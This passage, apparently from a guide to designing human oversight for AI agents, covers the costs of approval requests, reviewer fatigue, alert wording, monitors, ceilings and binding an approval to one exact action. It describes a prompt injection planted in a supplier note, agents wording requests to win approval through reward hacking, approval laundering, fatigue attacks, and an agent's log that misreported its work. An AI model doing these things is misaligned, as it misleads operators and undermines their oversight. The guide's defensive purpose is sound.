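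This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The monitor with the 5% rate classifies 95% of the actions correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% correctly and catch no breaches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy for this reason, and treats attention as a limited resource that each request uses up a little.

### Comparing the costs

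Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), proposed that software should weigh the expected benefits and costs of acting, asking the user and doing nothing. A simple version for an agent uses six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is a breach;
- *L*, the loss if a breach goes ahead;
- *V*, the value of the action if it is legitimate;
- *h*, the cost of interrupting the operator;
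- *c*, her catch rate;
- *e*, the share of legitimate actions that she wrongly refuses.

Suppose *L* is $500, *V* is $20, *h* is $1, *c* is 0.60 and *e* is 0.06. The last column shows the costs for an action with a 2% chance of being a breach.

| Response | Expected cost | Cost at *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | *pL* | $10.00 |
| Ask | *h* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*eV* | $6.18 |
| Stop | (1 − *p*)*V* | $19.60 |

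Asking has three drawbacks: it interrupts the operator, she may approve a breach, and she may refuse a legitimate action. Stopping prevents every breach but loses the value of every legitimate action.

Asking is cheaper than proceeding if the loss she can expect to prevent, *pcL*, is greater than the interruption plus the wrong refusals. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* > (*h* + *eV*) / (*cL* + *eV*) = 2.20 / 301.20 ≈ 0.7%

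Asking is cheaper than stopping if:

*p* < (*V* − *eV* − *h*) / ((1 − *c*)*L* + *V* − *eV*) = 17.80 / 218.80 ≈ 8.1%

The system should therefore proceed below 0.7%, ask between 0.7% and 8.1%, and stop above 8.1%. In the next table, one quantity changes at a time. Catch rates of 0.60 and 0.33 are the best and worst in Yan's experiment, and 0.14 is about the rate for Anthropic's testers.

| Change | Asking is cheapest when *p* is between |
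|---|---|
| None | 0.7% and 8.1% |
| Catch rate falls to 0.33 | 1.3% and 5.0% |
| Catch rate falls to 0.14 | 3.1% and 4.0% |
| Interruption costs $5 | 2.1% and 6.3% |
| Breach costs $5,000 | 0.07% and 0.9% |
| Legitimate action is worth $200 | 4.2% and 48% |

Asking a reviewer who catches few problems is rarely worthwhile. With a catch rate of 0.14, asking is worthwhile only in a narrow band around 3.5%. Below a catch rate of about 0.11, the system always does better to proceed or stop without asking her.

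For flagged actions, *p* is on average the monitor's precision, which in the example above was 8.3% with the worse monitor and 53% with the better one. Both exceed 8.1%, so with these figures the business should stop flagged actions instead of asking about them. With the worse monitor, stopping saves only about 35 cents per alert. With the better one, asking costs about $108 per alert and stopping about $9, because a careless approval is much more likely to let through a real breach.

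This result depends on the low value of the actions. If refusing a legitimate refund could lose a regular customer worth $200, the business should ask about the worse monitor's flags.

The operator may also welcome a breach, as the shop owner might with the $180 refund on the 24th. Here *p* should be the chance that she would object to the refund if she saw it, which the monitor can only guess. If *p* were the chance of a breach, it would be 100%, because the refund is certain to break the monthly cap, and stopping would look like the best option.

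The $1 for an interruption pays for two minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. Over many actions, interruptions can become the main expense. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a MongoDB technology executive, cites McKinsey figures showing that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, made up 20–25%. The figures are second-hand and describe one kind of agent, and Pan expects them to vary.

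### How requests affect one another

The calculation treats each request separately, but operators catch less as requests accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 coding-agent actions, many deliberately ambiguous. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%.

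With a capacity of 25 requests, when the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead. The best policy asked about 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Asking about fewer made the results worse because the system itself then allowed too many dangerous actions.

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation can't show where a real person's limit lies. But if approval fatigue does occur, each harmless request makes the operator review later ones less carefully.

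A fraudster could exploit this by sending a shop dozens of small, reasonable refund claims before a large false one. In Turan's simulation, a system that asked about 88% of routine actions let a harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that asked about 26% of routine actions resisted the attack until there had been about 100 harmless ones.

*Queue & AI* (2026) similarly concludes that reviewers of AI-written drafts should check fewer of them when busy, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. They should check more when errors have serious consequences or when their checks work well.

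The timing of a question matters too. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that each lack a piece of information and can ask the same person for it. They assign separate costs to notifying the person, answering the question and waiting for the answer. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because it can do that work while it waits. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

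One paper shows that no ranking based on each task alone always picks the best question to answer next. In simulations, the paper's proposed policy, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, cost 18–31% less on average than three standard rules. The results assume that every answer is correct, so they help with deciding which question to answer first but not with catching breaches.

### Where the estimates fail

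The calculation is reliable only if *p* is accurate. A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the actions it rates as 10% likely to be breaches turn out to be breaches. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, calibrated their monitor's risk score until its average error was 1.3 percentage points. That is a good result, though they measured it on artificial plans. But in the example above, the boundary between proceeding and asking was 0.7%, so an error of that size could easily put an action on the wrong side.

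Losses are also hard to estimate. Leaking a customer's address might cost the shop nothing, or it might put the customer in danger. Turan treated the loss from allowing an action that should be blocked as 50 times the loss from a false alarm. Before Turan added fatigue to the model, this ratio meant that asking about almost everything minimized the total loss. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have given a different result.

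People may disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" one labeled only 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than the simulated reviewers did, but a shop owner and her business partner could well differ in the same way.

Irreversible harm makes all these errors more serious. If a breach would cost $20,000, asking has a lower expected cost than proceeding once the probability of a breach, *p*, exceeds about 0.02%, and no monitor described here could reliably distinguish 0.01% from 0.03%. Expected cost is also a poor guide when a loss would close the business. A fixed rule is better for irreversible actions because it does not depend on *p*.

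*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) gives an example from digital wallets, where nobody can reverse a payment. The agent's first call returns a preview showing the source, destination, amount and fees. The software releases the key that authorises the payment only after recording a confirmation of exactly those details, so the agent can't get approval for one payment and make another. But the person can still approve a bad payment. An operator who never needs a certain action should ban it outright, as the shop owner did with sharing addresses.

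### Notices for reversible actions

A notice suits an action that the operator can undo. Suppose the shop's agent creates discount codes, and a bad one would cost $500 if customers used it. The owner reads about new codes in an evening list, at a cost of 25 cents each, and cancels half of the bad ones in time, at a cost of $10 each. With a 2% chance that a code is bad, the expected cost is:

$0.25 + 0.02 × (0.5 × $500 + 0.5 × $10) = $5.35

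Asking would cost $6.18, and proceeding silently would cost $10.00. The notice is slightly cheaper than asking because it takes less of her time and does not delay good codes. If she could not cancel the codes, the notice would cost $10.25, more than proceeding silently, because it would take her time without preventing anything.

A short delay can make some actions reversible. If the agent schedules a refund for six o'clock and tells the owner at noon, she has six hours to cancel it.

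### Rating actions by their potential harm

Giving each action a score is simpler than estimating every loss. Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, define criticality as a number from 0, for minimal potential harm, to 1, for extremely high potential harm. The agent asks permission only for actions that score above a threshold. They use potential harm because judging actual harm might require as much intelligence as making the agent safe. For example, sending a secret military report to "B.M." is critical whether B.M. is a colleague or an enemy agent.

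They suggest three reasons why an action may be critical:

- **The verb:** the action does something destructive to a valuable object. Smashing a laptop is critical, but smashing a banana is not.
- **The object:** the action involves something dangerous, such as detergent. This catches detergent in a salad, but also raises a false alarm about detergent in the laundry.
- **The operator's values:** the action involves a person or thing that the operator has listed as especially important. Putting a baby on the balcony contains no dangerous word, but could be very harmful in freezing weather.

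The overall score could be the highest of the three scores or their weighted sum. Using the highest seems safer, because one serious reason should be enough for the agent to ask the operator. A list of important things also suits non-technical operators, since the shop owner can name her customers' addresses and the business bank account without knowing which tools use them.

Spielberg and Azaria would set the threshold in four steps:

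1. Collect actions spread evenly across the levels of criticality.
2. Ask several people whether the agent should request permission for each one, and take the majority view.
3. Calculate each action's criticality with the model.
4. Choose the highest threshold that leaves 95% of the "permission required" actions above it.

This procedure targets 95% recall but doesn't account for false alarms. The evenly spread sample also contains far more dangerous actions than a normal week at the shop, so the owner couldn't use it to estimate how many requests to expect. She could estimate that by replaying the threshold on her past month's work. Spielberg and Azaria did not build a model, so there are no results to judge. A criticality score also leaves out the value of a legitimate action, so it isn't enough to decide whether to ask or stop.

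*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "criticality" to mean how much a wrong action at a given moment would change the final outcome. Estimating this could help supervisors decide when to pay attention.

### Blocking, confirming or revising a plan

Hossain and colleagues' NEXUS checks an agent's plan before any of it runs. Nine rules look for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible steps and overspending, and another check searches for passwords and sensitive data. Each problem has a severity, and a statistical model gives the whole plan a risk score from 0 to 1. NEXUS then goes down this list and applies the first line that matches:

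1. two or more critical problems: block the plan;
2. one critical problem and a risk score of at least 0.75: block it;
3. one critical problem and a lower risk score: ask the operator to confirm;
4. any high-severity problem: ask the operator to confirm;
5. any medium-severity problem: send the plan back to the agent to revise;
6. a risk score of at least 0.70: ask the operator to confirm;
7. anything else: allow the plan.

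An agent can resolve a problem by revising its plan, without disturbing the operator. If the shop's agent planned to email every customer about a late delivery, it could narrow the list to customers whose orders were late.

On 128 artificial test plans, NEXUS chose the right response for 64.1%, compared with 36.7% for its rules alone. Both versions detected the same unsafe plans. The improvement came from 35 plans that NEXUS correctly blocked but the rules alone would have sent to a person. However, these plans came from the same templates as its training data.

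A harder test used 200 plans that did not follow the wording of the rules. NEXUS never chose revision, although 40 plans called for it. According to the paper's table of decisions, it allowed 15 of these and sent 25 to the operator. It also asked the operator about 35 of the 71 plans it should have blocked. These counts are uncertain because the table implies an accuracy of 48.5%, while the paper reports 43.5%. GPT-4o, an older language model, chose correctly for 55.5% of the plans. Both were better at recognising that a plan was unsafe than at choosing the response.

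NEXUS's formula for balancing safety against usefulness also assumes that the operator catches every unsafe plan. It assigns penalties of 0.1 to a revision, 0.3 to a confirmation and 1 to a block, but counts an unsafe plan as harmful only if the system allows it without asking. If those 35 plans went to an operator who catches 60% of unsafe plans, she would approve 14 of them, and an operator who catches 14% would approve 30.

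### When to check a long task

An agent could ask for confirmation after every step of a long task, only at the end, or at some points in between. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents. Most looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected it, and waited for the agent to redo everything after it. Checking only at the end is therefore quick if the work is right but slow if the first step was wrong.

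Their model chooses the checks that minimise the expected time. Each step has a probability of being correct, and one mistake makes all later steps wrong until someone fixes it. If every step is 90% reliable, three steps in a row will be correct 73% of the time and ten steps only 35%. For each possible next check, the model adds up:

- the time the person needs for the check;
- the expected time to finish if everything so far is correct, multiplied by the chance of that;
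- for each step that might contain the first mistake, the chance of that multiplied by the time to find and correct the mistake, redo the work and finish the task.

The calculation works backwards from the last step, so at each step the best way to finish from any later point is already known. In one example, five steps have reliabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. After a check at step 1, the best schedule checks steps 2 and 3 separately, then runs the last two without a check between them.

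Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Checks at the points the model chose reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), compared with one check at the end. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

The extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. If the shop's agent has ten returns to process, the owner should probably look at the first one or two, because a misunderstanding of her returns policy would affect all the others.

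The savings may be smaller with better agents, because six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake. The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they check, which the catch rates above make doubtful. It counts only time, so it leaves out the harm from mistakes the agent can't undo, such as a refund that has already been paid. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

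Operators may also misjudge where checks are needed. Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few interruptions, although agents often failed at it.

### Limits on alerts per person

Industrial control rooms have long had too many alarms. The standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from an association of industrial equipment users also known as EEMUA 191, provide benchmarks for what operators can manage. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical targets for one operator:

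| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per hour | below 12 | above 18 |
| Alarms per day | below 288 | above 432 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 10 |
| Share with high priority | about 5% | above 15% |

The larger furniture business's 108 alerts a week are a small fraction of what these figures would allow. But the shop owner needs a much lower limit, because she has customers to serve and, unlike a control-room operator, isn't trained and employed to watch equipment. No study cited here has established a limit for people like her, so she might start with three requests a day and adjust from there.

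Industry's methods are more useful to her than its numbers. A few rules may cause most of the alerts, so she should check those first. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity and one went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which reduced the average alarm rate by 26%.

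Plant designers also include human failure in their safety calculations because an alarm protects a plant only if the operator responds, according to a white paper from Digital Refining. Some plants use unrealistic estimates of how often operators will fail to respond, especially where there are more alarms than anyone can manage. An agent's developer would make the same mistake by assuming that operators will catch every problem.

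Setting a target for alarm rates does not ensure that it is met. Lloyd's Register compared 11 ships with the industrial benchmarks and found an overwhelming number of alarms with little operational value. According to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea*, fewer than half of the ships met the benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour, and crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits.

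A limit on requests therefore needs a plan for when the agent exceeds it. Letting the extra actions through without review would be dangerous, particularly if someone is deliberately flooding the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, then slowing the work, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load reaches that maximum. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. The shop's agent could hold its remaining refunds until the evening and keep answering questions about stock.

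### Ceilings instead of alerts

For some conditions, a hard limit may be better than any alert. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts from people using OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. They used a language model to code what mattered to each writer and whether the agent had supported it. Posts about what the agent consumed and charged for were the least likely to describe a need that was met (35.3%, compared with 54.6% of all posts).

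One user set an alert at 40,000 tokens, after which the agent was supposed to shorten its context. Messages exceeded 100,000 tokens even when the user typed only "test". Ma and colleagues argue that people receive a spending alert after the agent has already made its decision. They recommend a ceiling that the agent cannot exceed.

A ceiling requires neither an estimate of *p* nor an attentive operator, and it limits the worst possible loss even if every other safeguard fails. The posts also suggest that people dislike supervising. Among posts whose main outcome was the effort of watching and managing the agent, only 29.4% described a need that was met.

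The study supports ceilings only indirectly, because it recorded complaints from early adopters, counted posts rather than people, and did not test whether ceilings work. An alert before the agent spends the money would also avoid the main objection, if the software holds the action until the user answers.

Some conditions need judgement. A refund ceiling allows refunds to loyal customers and fraudsters alike until the total reaches the limit, then blocks both. A numerical limit also can't enforce an instruction such as "be polite". Pan lists suspected fraud, a rejected loan and a large transfer to a new recipient as cases that may need a person.

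Ma and colleagues also allow for approvals. They distinguish between gates, which the user sets once, records, which the user reads afterwards, and requests, which the user must answer during the work. Most of the complaints they describe were about requests that repeated a settled question or appeared where the user could not answer. One satisfied user kept a single gate, which required a person's approval before anything went out.

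The shop owner can combine approval requests with a ceiling on refunds. The agent asks before a refund takes the month's total past her $1,500 cap, so she can make an exception for a good customer. At $2,000, the software blocks all further refunds until she raises the ceiling herself in the settings. Even if she approved every request without reading it, she would exceed her cap by at most $500 a month.

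## Writing the alert and getting an answer in time

The calculations above treated the operator's catch rate as fixed, but it depends partly on what the request shows her. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's proposed actions through one of four approval prompts. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful actions with the least detailed prompt and 24.2% with the most detailed.

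### How much the wording matters

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's condition.

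Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful actions:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

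The last two prompts contain the same facts, but with the log, the reader has to work out which earlier events matter. The final prompt quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and connects them with the statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reader can open the events behind that statement.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The arrangement accounted for 10 fewer harmful approvals out of 120, which could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer (95% credible interval, 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either arrangement.

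Fuller prompts also came with more refusals of harmless actions. In the previous section's cost example, with a $500 breach, a $20 action and a 2% chance of a breach, asking would still cost less with the fullest prompt ($6.19, plus about 14 cents for the extra reading time) than with the barest ($8.13). At a 0.1% chance, the fullest prompt would cost more ($3.95 against $2.94), because wrong refusals would lose more money than the prevented breaches would save. But asking is only worthwhile in this example when the chance of a breach is above about 1%, and the fullest prompt is already cheaper at that level.

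These rates are rough. Each prompt had only 20 users, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and half of the requests were harmful, far more than an operator would normally see.

### A technical prompt rewritten

On the 24th, the furniture shop's agent proposes the $180 refund that would break the monthly cap. A technical approval prompt might look like this (all details of the example are illustrative):

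```
payments.refunds.create(order="4471", amount=18000, method="original")
Allow? [y/n]
```

A plain alert for the same refund could read:

> **You said: "keep refunds under $1,500 a month"**
>
> The agent wants to refund $180 to Dana Hill, on the card she paid with, for a scratched table (order 4471).
>
> This would take the month's refunds from $1,340 to $1,520. You can't take the money back afterwards.
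>
> Agent's reason: Mrs Hill emailed this morning and asked for $180 off.
>
> Not confirmed: she sent no photo of the scratch.
>
> If you don't answer by 6 pm, no refund will go out. Mrs Hill will get a message that the shop is still looking into it.
>
> Approve once | Refuse | Change the amount | Ask a question | Send to Sam

The alert opens with the owner's condition, in her own words, because a general warning such as "this action involves money" would not tell her why this refund needs her attention. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues found that the monitor behind their prompt also did better when it had the user's own policy. Without the policy, it caught 30 instead of 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

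Their prompt described the consequence but left the reader to decide whether it broke the restriction. An alert about a spending cap can state the violation outright, because the sum shows whether the cap is exceeded. If a model flags a message as possibly impolite, the alert should show the operator the message and let her judge.

The second line replaces the command with its effect. The payment system counts in cents, so an owner could easily misread `amount=18000` as $18,000 instead of $180. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to prompts that showed commands instead of their effects. Even a short, routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` can be impossible to judge, because it runs whatever the script contains.

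The running total is there because a $180 refund looks harmless by itself. The next sentence covers reversal. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an action, whether it matched what they wanted, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) likewise says that agents most need permission for actions that are costly, irreversible or against the user's preferences. Some harm is permanent. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 Guardian report that Meta's Muse agent gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house.

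Any statement about whether an action can be undone has to be accurate for that particular action. If the agent has scheduled the refund for six o'clock, the alert should give the owner that time and a cancel button. "This can be undone" would be misleading if undoing it meant asking Mrs Hill to send the money back.

The missing photo gets its own line in the alert so that the owner doesn't have to notice for herself that it's missing. She may not mind, because Mrs Hill has bought from her for years. The owner is worth asking because she knows things like this that the agent could not have known.

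"Approve once" covers this refund and leaves the cap at $1,500. "Change the amount" lets her offer $120, which would bring the month's total to $1,460. "Ask a question" lets her have the agent request a photo while the refund stays on hold. "Send to Sam" passes the decision to her assistant. With only yes and no, she would have to refuse the refund and then write new instructions to get any of these results. The buttons should look alike, because a large green "Approve" beside a small grey "Refuse" would push her towards approving.

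### Getting people to notice, understand and act

*ChatIDS* (2023) summarises three reasons why non-experts disregard security warnings: they don't fully understand them, they don't trust them, or they expect that following them will have a downside. It recommends brief, non-technical messages that describe the risk, how it affects the reader personally and what to do about it. Trying to frighten people into complying has proved ineffective, so the refund alert shows the owner the amount of money involved and leaves out words like "danger".

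*A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) draws seven recommendations from 97 papers, the first of which is to get the reader's attention. In one of the studies, nobody noticed a security indicator, so nobody reached the explanation behind it. The review suggests sending important messages through more than one channel, such as an email and an immediate notification.

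People put the task they are busy with before security. The shop owner will probably see the alert on a locked phone while she is helping a customer, so the first line has to make sense on its own. The preview should also leave out private details, such as a customer's address, because anyone near the phone could read them.

Many of the papers call for plain language, but some recommend technical terms for credibility, and participants in one study found slightly technical words such as "encrypting" reassuring and professional. In the refund alert, the order number adds credibility because the owner can use it to check that the order exists, though she doesn't need it to understand the request.

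One study that Carreira and colleagues cite found that nearly half of users accept security advice because they trust whoever gives it. A fraudster could exploit that trust by sending the owner a fake request to approve a refund. She would be safer answering only inside the app she normally uses, and never through a link in a message.

The review also recommends adapting messages to the reader's knowledge and situation. An owner who set the cap herself doesn't need it explained, but an assistant covering for her may need a sentence on why it exists. Icons can help a reader scan a message, but they don't replace the text. A blind operator needs an alert that works with a screen reader.

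This advice comes from a related field, and the review collected recommendations without measuring which ones help most. Only 20 of the 97 papers were about warnings or notifications, and most of the research was done in the US and other English-speaking countries. The right response to a security warning is usually to stop, but the owner may be right to approve the refund to Mrs Hill. An alert that led the owner to refuse everything would be a failure, even if refusing counted as compliance.

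### Showing how the agent got there

An operator who doubts a request may want to see the steps that led to it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tried several ways of showing these steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some knowledge of agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays a trace of its plan, actions and screenshots.

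In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and checked the results using the full trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

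Two people wanted the agent to combine its questions into one interruption. Four wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent called them back for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal.

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps;
- a paragraph explaining the answer, with links to the evidence;
- a specification, which listed the requirements of the task, marked those the agent had met, and set out the assumptions it had made.

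When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People also took longest with the specification, nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan reassured them even though the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one step.

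In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence. They compared this display with the ordinary trace. Each of the 12 new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
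| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display produced two more correct judgements out of 48, which is no meaningful improvement. People recognised errors faster, but with so few participants this could also be chance. They became more confident when they were wrong, though the confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

The green ticks may have contributed to this. They were based on the agent's trace, so the display showed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a column of ticks could have raised people's confidence. This gives the shop a reason to list what nobody has checked and to leave out any tick based only on the agent's own report.

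Listing the agent's assumptions seems more useful because it gives the operator something to disagree with. If the alert lists the assumption that the courier scratched the table, the owner may remember that Mrs Hill collected it herself. The studies tested answers to research questions after the agent had finished, not approvals before an action, so they can't show how much a list of assumptions would raise the catch rate.

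### Keeping the agent from arguing its own case

If the agent has misunderstood the task, any alert it writes will contain the same misunderstanding. This is a risk of letting the agent write the whole alert, which would be the simplest approach because the agent can describe what it is trying to do. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent logged that it had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant read the log and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

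Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, raise two further problems. The reasoning an agent displays may not match the process that produced its action. An agent might also nudge people towards approval through reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score well in training. If training rewards finished tasks, an agent could learn to describe its requests in whatever way gets them approved.

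The agent could also pass on someone else's persuasion. Suppose a customer falsely writes in an email that the owner has already agreed to a refund. If the agent believes this, it may write "Refund already agreed" in its request to the owner. She approves several refunds a week, so she may assume she agreed and forgot.

A separate program can produce the description from records that the agent can't change:

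1. The checking software holds the refund call and reads the amount, order number and payment method from it.
2. It finds the customer's name in the order record and the month's total in the payment records.
3. It puts these values into a sentence that someone wrote in advance for refunds.
4. It adds the agent's reason on a separate, labelled line, with the customer's original email one tap away.

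The owner now has a chance to notice if the agent has misread the order. For example, the alert might name Mr Osei as the recipient but give a reason about Mrs Hill's table. The owner would not have seen this contradiction in the agent's own account.

If an action has no prepared sentence, a second language model needs to describe it. Like the judge earlier, this model should read only the held call and the relevant records, not the agent's explanation. A program can then check the names and amounts in the description against the call, but the description might still leave out the important consequence.

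Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built their prompt on this principle. Their monitor records the agent's actual calls and tracks which files the agent used to make other files. In tests on 120 harmful cases, it flagged 107, missed 7 and reported 6 as "unknown" because its records were incomplete. When the researchers removed some of the records, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69.

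An alert should tell the operator about such gaps, for example, "The agent ran a script, and the shop has no record of what it changed". Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues suggest sending people these unknown cases because the software can block clear violations on its own. They acknowledge that a confident but wrong description could mislead the operator as badly as the agent's own account. The volunteers in their study saw only correct statements, so it remains unclear whether people would catch an incorrect one.

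### Delivering the request

A well-written request still fails if it reaches the owner after the refund has gone out, or if the agent loses its record of the task while she decides. Delivery has seven steps.

1. Pause the agent and save its state. The software should store the proposed action, the completed steps and the question outside the agent's context window, where compaction can't remove them. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a pause that can last for months without keeping the agent running. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes a similar pause that uses no computing power. The system also has to handle work already in progress, and Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should stop at once or finish its current step. For the shop, finishing an email draft is harmless, but finishing a batch of refunds is not.

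2. Choose the person. The request should go to someone who knows the work and has the authority to refuse. The owner might let Sam decide on refunds up to $300 but keep any exception to the monthly cap for herself. A request to a shared inbox may sit there because everyone assumes that someone else will answer it.

3. Choose the channel. A request that pauses the agent needs an immediate message and perhaps a second channel. A notice about a reversible action can wait for an evening list. If both arrive with the same sound, the owner can't tell whether she needs to pick up the phone. She must also be able to answer from wherever she reads the message. Summer Yue saw her agent's messages on her phone but could stop it only from her computer.

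4. Set a deadline that fits the work. Cloudflare's sample code for an expense claim sends a reminder after 4 hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours, and lets the approval request expire after 7 days. This would be too slow for the shop, whose owner wants every complaint answered within a day. If the refund request goes out at noon, a reminder could follow at two, Sam could receive it at four, and it could lapse at six.

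5. Decide what happens if nobody answers. Cloudflare suggests either escalating or rejecting the request, and Temporal's example cancels the action. Silence should never count as approval for something irreversible, because the owner may simply be driving. A scheduled action that goes ahead unless she cancels it is effectively a notice, and suits only cases where she could live with missing it. Refusal by default has a cost too. If Mrs Hill heard nothing, the condition would survive but the goal of answering her within a day would not, so the alert promises her a holding reply. That reply must not tell her that the shop has refused the refund, since nobody has decided yet.

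6. Group related requests. If one damaged delivery leads to three refunds, the owner should see them together, as she would in a plan, and still be able to approve two and refuse the third. Grouping also saves interruptions. But a request to email the whole customer list doesn't belong in a group of small refunds, where she might approve it along with the rest. An urgent request shouldn't wait for a group to fill up.

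7. Escalate to someone who can decide. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, calls for escalation paths when the first reviewer is unavailable. Sam needs the whole request, including any question the owner has already asked. If the owner approves at the same moment as Sam refuses, the software needs a rule, and letting the refusal win is the safer one. Someone who runs a shop alone has nobody to escalate to and must rely on the default.

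AWS also advises logging each human decision with the time and the reviewer's identity. The shop's log should also include the alert as it appeared on screen. If the owner later regrets a refund, she can then see whether she misjudged the facts or never received them.

### Tying the approval to the exact action

Suppose the owner approves a $180 refund for Mrs Hill, and the agent then reads a second email asking for $280 to be sent to a different card. If the software stored only "refund approved", the larger payment could go through. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the person approved.

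The digital wallet described earlier avoids this by releasing its key only for the payment the person confirmed. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, applies the same idea to purchases. In his hypothetical example, an employee verifies her identity with a face scan and approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a new shipping address. The scan still proves who she is, but she has not seen the new order. He argues that a material change to the supplier, destination, total or payment instructions should cancel the approval and require a new one.

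For the refund, the software would work as follows:

1. It stores the details shown in the alert: $180, Mrs Hill, order 4471 and the original card.
2. When the owner approves, it attaches her approval to those details, marks it as valid for one use, and sets an expiry time.
3. Just before the payment, it compares the agent's call with the stored details.
4. If they match and the approval is still valid, it sends the money and marks the approval as used. If anything differs, it blocks the payment and prepares a new alert.

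The last alert should point out the change, for example "You approved a $180 refund. The agent's new request is for $280." Otherwise the owner may think she is seeing the same request twice and approve it without reading.

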